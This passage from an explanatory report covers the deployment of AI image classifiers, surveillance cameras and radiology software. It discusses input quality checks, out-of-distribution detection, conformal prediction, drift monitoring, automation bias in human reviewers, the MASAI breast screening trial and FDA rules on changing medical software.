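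La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, called the Games a pretext for introducing the technology and feared that face recognition would follow. Some users' wishes partly support this concern. SNCF's operators said it would be useful to search automatically for people in real time, and police in Cannes wanted to track number plates. The committee found no use of the software that was discriminatory or outside the legal limits, but considered both to be real risks.

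Critics also worried about automation bias. France's human rights commission, the CNCDH, warned in *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) that staff might carry out the machine's suggestions instead of checking them. RATP's staff didn't act on every alert, since they forwarded only 14 of 2,085. But the experiment didn't measure whether they paid less attention to cameras that raised no alert.

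Amnesty International says such systems are ineffective against crime, according to the Institut Mines-Télécom. The French experiment can't confirm or refute this, because it did not compare crime in places with and without the software.

### After March 2025

The committee left politicians to decide whether to drop the experiment, extend it or make it permanent. It thought there were too few products and the events were too unusual for a general verdict on the technology.

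Later parliamentary reviews were similarly cautious. The upper house, the Sénat, found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, but saw several reasons to extend the experiment. A report by the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, also called a verdict premature and an extension justified. The original legal authorization ended on 31 March 2025, so live use after that date requires a newer law. Another Assemblée nationale report, on the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, discusses running the experiment at those Games.

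*Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, October 2026) reported that the city of Toulouse had tested controversial video-analysis software. The test may not have been part of the Olympic experiment, because French law separately allows police to analyse recorded footage in criminal investigations. The article quotes someone saying that the technology is ready to find a person from a photograph on live street cameras if the law ever permits it.

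## Checking inputs and watching for drift

Staff in Paris switched cameras off in heavy rain. Software can similarly withhold a result for a single image, which researchers call abstention. Hospitals can also check the combined results from thousands of images to see whether something has changed since the developers tested the classifier.

### The right kind of scan

The simplest check reads the description that a scanner attaches to each file. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe software that six Canadian hospitals use to run classifiers. At the Montreal Heart Institute, the software sends X-ray videos of the heart's arteries to three models. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, it created 607 jobs and stopped 92 before any model ran because the files contained no video of the right type. Staff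 can see the reason for each refusal, so they won't mistake a missing result for a normal one. A check like this would also stop a chatbot from describing a scan that never arrived.

But it can't catch every mix-up. Over 13 weeks, clinicians at the institute rated 140 results negatively, and in 19 cases they complained of the wrong series of images or the wrong side of the body.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

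A file of the right type may still be too blurred or dark to read. Google ran into this problem in Thailand when it introduced software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply, while the software could answer in under ten minutes.

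Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Google had trained the software on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

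Refusing these images probably prevented some confident misses, since a shadow can hide signs of disease. It's hard to say how many, because the software gave no result to compare with a diagnosis. The drawbacks were easier to see. Patients had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, and nurses spent time retaking photographs they believed showed healthy eyes.

Thailand wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million. If the software rejected the images of a fifth of them, the 200 eye specialists would have 540,000 extra appointments, or 2,700 each. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether to refer the patient.

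The evidence on whether the software rejected too many images is mixed. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested it on stored Thai images. When it disagreed with a local grader about whether an image was usable, independent experts sided with the software 70.9% of the time. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a trial with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, in which the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. But according to *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025), the software called too many images ungradable in that trial. The specialists thought only 64% of the referred images they assessed needed referral, and an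 expert panel put the figure at 58%. Both findings could be right, because a patient with a poor photograph may not need referral.

Later results depended heavily on the clinic. Tran and colleagues report that at American primary care sites, where most operators had never photographed a retina, 90% of patients had usable images at the first attempt. That rose to 97% once staff dilated pupils where necessary. At a Taiwanese hospital, only 69% of the images were good enough, even though a trained technician took them all in a dark room.

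Google's software still rejects about the same share of images in India as it did in Thailand. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software rejected 20.9% of a sample as ungradable, while human graders rejected 13.1%. The software rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients. Clouded eyes and pupils that don't open fully may explain the difference. Google deliberately made the quality check strict to protect the classifier's accuracy, and the clinics refer anyone whose image fails.

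A minimum image quality for police searches might have excluded the image from the Detroit watch theft. But a quality check wouldn't have helped with the Philips mammograms in St. Gallen, which radiologists had no trouble reading.

### Spotting unfamiliar images

A mammography classifier can't usefully classify an X-ray of a hand, however sharp, so developers have also built detectors for out-of-distribution inputs. The easiest detector to build rejects an image if the classifier's highest score falls below a cutoff. This can't work against an input scored near 1, because a cutoff high enough to reject a false replicator scored at 0.9999 would also reject every genuine replicator scored at 0.999.

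Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, then showed it robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. When it labelled one of the unfamiliar instruments a "grasper", its average confidence was 94%, compared with 79% for that label on familiar images. A confidence cutoff would therefore tend to reject the familiar images rather than the unfamiliar ones.

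Another approach looks inside the network. Just before the final step, the network has converted the image into a list of numbers called features. Developers can record the average list, μ, for each category in the training data, along with a table, Σ, of how much the features vary and how they vary together. They then measure how far a new image's list, x, lies from each average:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

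This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to the usual spread. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A difference of 5 adds 25 to the sum under the square root if it is in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it is in the second. The detector rejects an image that is far from every category, however high its score. It should catch the scaled-up images that Hein and colleagues described, because a raw output can grow without limit only if some of the features also do.

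Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. The table shows how well three of them separated familiar images from related but unfamiliar ones, such as scans showing a different disease. The last column shows how many unfamiliar images each detector rejected on average when its cutoff also rejected 5% of familiar ones.

| Detector | AUC, tissue slides | AUC, surgical videos | AUC, brain scans | Unfamiliar images rejected |
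|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 8% |
| Distance, using the final features | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Distance, using many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 88% |

Rejecting images at random would have caught 5% of the unfamiliar ones, so the highest score was almost useless for detecting them. The 88% is probably too optimistic, because the researchers tuned that detector using examples from the same unfamiliar collections, which a hospital wouldn't have in advance. The detector also relies on early layers, which respond to colours and edges, so it is good at detecting a new scanner but much worse at detecting a new type of cell on slides from the same scanner and laboratory.

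Detecting a new scanner is useful, but rejecting all its images may not be. The software may need only a new threshold, as in London.

Detectors that screen out unsuitable images do better in tests where those images are easy to recognize. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports a detector that made one mistake on 100 images. Half were brain MRI scans, and the rest were images such as photographs and X-rays. The paper acknowledges that the test left out damaged MRI scans and brain CT scans, which would be harder to tell apart from ordinary brain MRI. Even obvious outliers can get through if a detector is set to accept nearly all normal images. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors on a collection of 3.1 million non-medical images. When set to accept 99% of normal images, all but three detectors let through more than 30% of the most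 extreme outliers.

Security cameras would produce too many false rejections for anyone to check. Even at one frame a second, a detector that rejected 5% of ordinary frames would discard about 30 million a day from Baltimore County's school cameras, and a gun in one of those frames would go unnoticed. It would make more sense to alert staff when the detector rejects most of one camera's frames, since fog or a dirty lens may be blocking the view.

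### Asking several models

A hospital usually can't measure distances inside a commercial product because the manufacturer doesn't give it access to the features. But it can run other models on the same scan and see whether they agree. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain.

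| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the detector | 1,479 scans | 138 scans |
| At least one disagreed | 848 scans | 454 scans |

The detector was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five models agreed with it and on 35% of the others. The scans with any disagreement contained 77% of its errors, but a radiologist would have had to recheck 45% of all scans to find them. Fang and colleagues propose a stricter rule that warns the radiologist only when few or none of the models agree with the detector.

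Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on the base rate. If 5% of patients had a bleed, warnings about positive results would improve accuracy substantially and cause few false alarms. False alarms from warnings about negative results would outweigh the gain, because the detector was already right about 98% of the time on those results.

The 138 shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or things that look like blood on a scan. All five models had learned from the same collection, so it isn't surprising that they got the same images wrong. Adding more models trained on that collection would probably help little.

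### A guarantee that depends on familiar data

None of these methods guarantees how often the classifier will be right. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, by giving a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. A simple version with a 90% guarantee works like this:

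1. Set aside 999 labelled images that the classifier didn't see in training.
2. For each image, subtract the score for the correct label from 1. A score of 0.7 leaves a shortfall of 0.3.
3. Sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest and use the 900th as the cutoff.
4. For a new image, list every label whose shortfall is no greater than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.8, the list includes every label with a score of at least 0.2. A skin photograph that scores 0.55 for a mole, 0.3 for melanoma and below 0.2 for every other label would get the answer "mole or melanoma".

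The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the other 999. Its shortfall is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the correct label is on the list. The assumption that every ordering of the images is equally likely is called exchangeability.

The 90% is an average, so results can be worse for particular groups. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested a more elaborate version on photographs of seven skin conditions. It met its target overall, but the lists included the correct label more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma.

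The problem is worse in breast screening. With a base rate of 0.8%, a system that answered "no cancer" for every woman would be right 99.2% of the time, so it could meet a 90% guarantee while missing every cancer. Developers can calibrate each category separately, but they need enough labelled cancers. The method also gives little information in uncertain cases, because with only two categories, its only alternative to a single answer is to list both.

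Distribution shift removes the guarantee. If a new scanner lowers the scores for correct labels, the shortfalls tend to be larger than those in the calibration set, so a new image is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage, the share of lists containing the correct label, fell below its target when they applied a tumour classifier to tissue slides from two new hospitals. Changing only the proportion of tumours also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating restored it but required 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals.

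*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models that use patient records, not images. On a second group of patients, coverage fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. For two of the models, nearly every list contained just one label, so the answers looked certain even though about three quarters were wrong.

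By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that in retinal screening, the lists of labels produced by conformal prediction contained the correct one about as often as intended, even where lists made from the raw scores almost never did. According to the paper, this doesn't make the result reliable for any individual patient. The method also wouldn't catch a fooling input, because a score of 0.9999 for one label produces a list with only that label.

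### How soon a change becomes visible

The checks described so far apply to one image at a time, but a small change in a classifier's accuracy shows up only across many patients. Some changes are much easier to detect than others.

Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week and its software normally flags 4% of them, or about 40, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the rate jumps to 11%, the software flags about 110 women, 11 standard deviations more than expected. Anyone watching the rate would notice within a week, and probably on the first or second day. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes this kind of monitoring in the London trial.

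Now suppose that the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Only women with cancer provide evidence of this. The service might use a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation gives the number of cancers it needs:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard bell curve corresponding to 5% and 80%. At eight cancers a week, the service would need about nine weeks to collect 69 cancers, even if it learned every diagnosis immediately. Some of the missed cancers might not come to light for years. If the fault affected only one machine that scanned a quarter of the women, collecting 69 from that machine would take about 35 weeks.

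Testing more often leads to more false alarms. A service that ran this test every nine weeks would have about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Monitoring the images avoids the wait for diagnoses. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. They used a network to compress each X-ray into a short list of numbers, added the classifier's outputs, and tested whether recent lists differed from older ones. This method detected the first wave of the pandemic after a delay, even though the classifier's AUC, averaged over 14 conditions, hardly changed.

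The AUC may have stayed steady because the classifier kept working well, in which case monitoring didn't fail. But an average over 14 conditions can hide a problem with one of them, and Kore and colleagues found that scores for single conditions were more sensitive to change. An alarm about the images is a reason for a hospital to investigate, but it doesn't show that the classifier is making more mistakes.

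Sample size matters here too. When the researchers artificially increased the proportion of men, 500 X-rays were never enough to detect the change. With 4,000 X-rays, they detected a 40% increase. A hospital taking 1,000 a week would need a month to collect that many, so this kind of monitoring isn't always quicker than waiting for diagnoses.

### Monitoring in practice

Researchers disagree about how much monitoring hospitals do. Fang and colleagues write that radiology software is "commonly unmonitored once deployed", while Kore and colleagues say hospitals commonly track accuracy but less often track the images. They may disagree partly because hospitals check accuracy only occasionally. According to Fang and colleagues, radiologists must label scans by hand for these checks, so most cover only a small sample.

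The platform in Montreal records every input and output so staff can look for drift, and it runs new models in the background before clinicians see their results. But only two of the six hospitals use it on current patients. Clinicians in Montreal rated 14.9% of the reports, and 78.1% of their ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating the 78.1% as an accuracy rate, because clinicians are more likely to review flagged cases and cases where they disagree with the model.

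Monitoring has also caught changes outside imaging. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, noticed a shift in the results of one blood test in mid-2023. The test was one of 48 inputs to a model Clalit was using to predict hospital admissions. The model gave that test little weight, so the shift did no serious damage.

Brant and colleagues' study in India is the best example of a long-running programme with published results. About once a quarter, the team randomly sampled around 400 images from all the sites using Google's eye software, and American ophthalmologists graded them. The study covers 4,537 patients whom Aravind Eye Hospitals screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. For the two most serious stages of retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It underestimated the severity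 of four of these cases but still rated them bad enough to refer, so it would have sent every patient with serious disease to a specialist.

These are very good results, with two reservations. The study included only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. The sample also contained only 146 serious cases, or about eight a quarter. At that rate, collecting 69 would take more than two years, so the programme is much better at showing that the software has worked well on average than at catching a sudden decline. Even so, Brant and colleagues believed theirs was the first large study of its kind for any approved AI product in ophthalmology.

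Camera operators would find such a programme harder to run. Staff in Paris rarely checked for missed events, and the figures from Baltimore County cover only alerts. A school could not reasonably wait until its cameras had recorded 69 real guns, so it would have to use staged tests to measure any fall in sensitivity.

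## Whether human review catches the errors

Monitoring can show that a classifier has become less accurate, but usually long after it has made the mistakes. Adami proposed to Smith an independent check and a human in the loop, which would have to catch each mistake before anyone acts on it. In Avida, running the program provides the independent check, but a person who only looked at the program's letters would have little reason to overrule the classifier.

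In breast screening, the equivalent of running the program is the follow-up after a recall, when a woman gets further images and, if necessary, a biopsy, which examines the tissue itself. A woman whose cancer nobody flagged doesn't get a biopsy, so this check corrects false positives but not misses.

For a human check to work, the reviewer must have information that the software lacks, such as an earlier mammogram. The radiologists who overlooked many of the tampered mammograms had only the tampered images. The reviewer also needs enough time to look properly, enough skill to be right where the software is wrong, and the authority to stop any response the flag has triggered. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers cancelled the alert, but that didn't stop the police. Some systems have no reviewer, such as Adami's example of a sensor on a Mars rover that has to analyse samples on the spot.

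### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time may accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists in a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

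| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. A wrong rating isn't necessarily a missed cancer, though. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI system was simulated, so the results describe reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

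In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software, which marks suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

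The software's false alarms did less harm. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the software had wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software showed a score from 10 to 100 with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about a patch that would otherwise have worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding when they worked alone. Only two did so when the software displayed marks scored 35, 35 and 10.

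Eye-tracking suggests that the extra misses came partly from readers looking less closely at the cancers the software had missed. With the software, their eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second in those cancers (0.44 against 0.47). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a separate experiment in which radiologists with AI support looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but spent a second longer on the lesion. Narrowing the search like this helps if the software has marked the right place. The change in gaze in Taib and colleagues' study was small compared with the loss of sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them.

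Long experience with good software could make this worse. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in the software's performance after an update to the software or the X-ray machine (as happened in Aberdeen).

### Deciding first and seeing the answer later

Having radiologists judge a scan before they see the software's answer is of little use if they can then change their judgment. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this precaution in Milan, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the software's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after deciding for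 themselves, they still switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9%.

The error rates fell by about half when the radiologists also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the software. Heat maps may help less in practice. Those in the study presumably came from the software's original calculation, so they wouldn't have matched the ratings that the researchers had altered. If the software had made the mistake itself, the heat map would have matched the wrong rating and might have made it more convincing.

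People don't always follow software this readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with software. In 67 of the 560 assessments, they crossed an important 25% threshold to agree with the software. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports the rate of automation bias as 7% (38 out of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the software gave no contrary advice, so the rate among experts who received wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more common.

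*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online participants judged things they knew little about. The mammography experiments, however, found large effects in specialists doing familiar work. They also contained far more software errors than a screening service would normally see. It isn't clear which way this affects the results, though readers might be more suspicious when errors are frequent than when they are rare.

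### Distrust of correct flags

Reviewers can also trust software too little. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and Lunit's software each assessed mammograms from nearly 55,000 women, and radiologists then discussed the flagged ones. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how often these discussions led to a recall.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
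|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The software only | 4.6% | 22% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only one radiologist had flagged, the service recalled 142 women and found about five cancers. For every 1,000 that only the software had flagged, it recalled 46 women and found about ten cancers. The radiologists may have dismissed some real cancers that only the software had detected. But they may instead have recalled the clear cases and been right to dismiss the rest. The researchers were still waiting for follow-up that could show which explanation was correct.

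*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found similar wariness in France. Second readers saw marks made by a first reader, which was either a radiologist or software. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was software, after adjusting for whether the first reader had been right. Telling second readers whether the marks came from a radiologist or software raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

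Even so, the final decisions were less accurate with software as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the software had produced more false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers corrected fewer than half of the errors, catching 20 of 52 missed cancers and rejecting 193 of 394 false alarms. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly flagged.

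### Choosing a face from a list

People who check face recognition results often make mistakes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of candidates from software that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adult faces. Trained passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. White later wrote in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (Route Fifty, 2018) that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time.

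Specialist examiners do better, but their average error rate in such tests is still around 30%, according to Stewart and Kukucka (2025) in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They add that these tests used clearer images than police usually have. *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* found that even experienced reviewers made more false alarms and fewer correct identifications with lists of 100 faces than with shorter lists. The examiner whose choice led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest had two lists of 243.

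To test whether the software's score influences people, Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 online participants a picture of a robber and three candidates with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But the scores had no effect on which face they finally chose. More worryingly, 74% of the participants chose someone, although all three candidates were presumably innocent.

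Participants did favor a candidate when, in a second task, they were told he had committed similar crimes. He was again picked at random, but he received 51% of the identifications, when chance would have given him a third. The order of the search results may matter too, at least for fingerprints. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search, and examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top.

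Hiding the software's score doesn't always help, because a bare yes or no can also mislead people. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They were equally accurate whether they saw the software's score or only its verdict, but those who saw only the verdict leaned towards declaring a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Every participant made at least one mistake, although the software made none on these photographs.

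Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, also found that people matched faces more accurately with the software's help than without it, but less accurately than the software alone. Participants overruled many of its correct answers and often left its errors uncorrected, even on pairs that people normally find easy. This doesn't justify the police acting on the software's answer alone, because the software has no information about where a suspect was at the time of the crime. But a reviewer needs evidence of that kind in addition to the two photographs the software compared.

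### Line-ups built around a match

Police may look for this extra evidence in a witness line-up. The strength of a witness's choice as evidence depends on how much more often witnesses pick guilty suspects than innocent ones. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit in 60% of the line-ups that include him. If police found an innocent suspect through a number plate, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the other men in the line-up do, and witnesses might pick him 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which would raise a 10% chance of guilt to 40%.

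If software selected a suspect for his likeness to the culprit, as in Williams's case, the line-up mostly tests the same likeness again. Witnesses might pick him 50% of the time even if he is innocent, so being picked multiplies the odds of his guilt by only 1.2, which raises a 10% chance of guilt to about 12%.

The line-up would be fairer if the other people in it looked as much like the culprit as the suspect does. Stewart and Kukucka similarly suggest adding to the examiner's list people who look like the suspect but died before the crime. Picking one of them would be an obvious mistake, whereas wrong choices are currently hard to detect. They also recommend shuffling the list, hiding the scores at least until the examiner has recorded a decision, and having a second examiner check the result without knowing the first one's decision.

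### The MASAI trial

Radiologists and software worked well together in MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening at four Swedish sites. For about half of the 105,915 women, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without software.

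*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. The table also includes counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

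| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also reduced the number of readings by 44%, which implies that about 12% of the mammograms in that group had a second reading.

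The trial doesn't establish that the new method reduces interval cancers. It recorded 12% fewer, the figure news coverage emphasized, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the new method was at most 20% worse, and it did.

The increase in cancers found at screening is much clearer, though it's harder to say how much it benefited the women. Randomly chosen groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the software group and 355 in the comparison group. Many of the extra 65 would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. They also make the difference in sensitivity look larger, because undiscovered cancers in the comparison group don't count as misses.

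These results are compatible with the large drop in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found. Software can only mislead readers about the cancers it misses, and in their test it had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If it missed one in ten cancers in ordinary screening, and readers' sensitivity for those fell by 32 percentage points, overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points. An improvement of 3.6 points on the other nine tenths would make up for it.

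Several features of MASAI probably helped the radiologists. The software never cleared a woman by itself, and a false flag led to a second reading, not directly to a recall. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. All the mammograms came from one type of machine, so the trial avoided the mismatched thresholds that arose in St. Gallen. But the trial tested these features together, so it can't show which mattered most. Many Swedish regions have already started using software this way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

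Having a person read every mammogram also protects women when the software doesn't run. De Vries and colleagues report that an IT error in Aberdeen kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the software. Radiologists read those images anyway and found cancer at the same rate as among the other women.

### Three ways to arrange the check

The table compares two independent readers, a single reader who sees the software's answer, and a remote reviewer who confirms alerts.

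| What the check needs | Two blind readers with arbitration | One reader shown the software's answer | Remote reviewer of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the software lacks | Two separate judgements, often with earlier images | Often earlier images, but the answer can sway the reader | Sometimes video, otherwise the same picture |
| Time | Usually enough | Usually enough, though marks slow reading | Seconds or minutes |
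| Skill | Specialist readers | Specialists, but beginners are easier to mislead | Depends on the company and its training |
| Authority to stop the response | Yes, before any recall | Yes, before any recall | Only if cancelling the alert also stops the responders |
| Chance to catch a miss | Yes | Yes, but the reader may search less carefully | No, because only flagged images arrive |

Two readers who don't see each other's assessments come closest to an independent check, and software can serve as one of them. ScreenTrustCAD found that one radiologist plus software detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. The number of recalls depends on how the screening service resolves disagreements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found changes in recalls ranging from a modest fall to a 90% rise, with the largest increases where a flag from either reader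 was enough to recall a patient. Arbitration reduces these false alarms, but arbitrators may also dismiss the software's correct flags.

Using one reader costs less than using two. Most women in the software group of MASAI had only one reader, so this arrangement can work well despite automation bias. Lowering the threshold for marks would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but it would also lengthen reading times. Taib and colleagues' readers took 25 seconds over a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more. Sorting mammograms by risk may also affect how people read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their standards when a list contains more cancers than usual.

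Remote review is the weakest of the three. It can remove a false alarm about a crisp packet, but the reviewer would never see a gun that the software missed. A police officer near a live face recognition camera is better placed to catch errors, because the officer can speak to the person and check their identity. A remote reviewer can get more information from video or a second camera, but this extra checking delays the response if the threat is real.

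## Rules on testing, changing and withdrawing deployed systems

The people who check a classifier's flags often have no power over the classifier. During the Paris Olympics, staff couldn't pause a camera that kept raising false alarms unless an interior ministry official was present. Laws, regulators and courts determine what a company must show before anyone uses its software, what it may change afterwards, which failures it must report and who can switch the software off. These rules are much stricter for medical software than for security camera software.

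### Changing medical software after release

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell scan-reading software. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company usually doesn't have to run a trial on new patients.

A company used to need a new application to make a significant change later, but it can now include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Other changes may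 still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Suppose a company sells mammography software that flags scores of 60 or more out of 100. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company may choose a separate threshold, between 40 and 80, for each model of X-ray machine. It may not retrain the classifier.
2. It tests the new threshold on mammograms that it didn't use to choose it, including 200 from women with confirmed cancer.
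3. The threshold passes if the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity lie entirely above 85% and 90%.
4. If no threshold passes, hospitals stop using the software on that model.

If the software flagged 182 of the 200 cancers, its sensitivity would be 91%, with an interval from about 86% to 95%, so it would pass that part of the test. If there were only 35 cancers, as on the Philips machine in St. Gallen, flagging 32 would also give a sensitivity of 91%, but the interval would start at about 77% and the threshold would fail. Collecting 200 cancers from ordinary screening would take about 25,000 examinations, so the company would need images from several services.

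The FDA's rules don't apply in Aberdeen, but a plan like this could have helped there. Time constraints and governance rules kept the team from setting new thresholds, and the change might have been quicker if everyone had agreed on the test beforehand.

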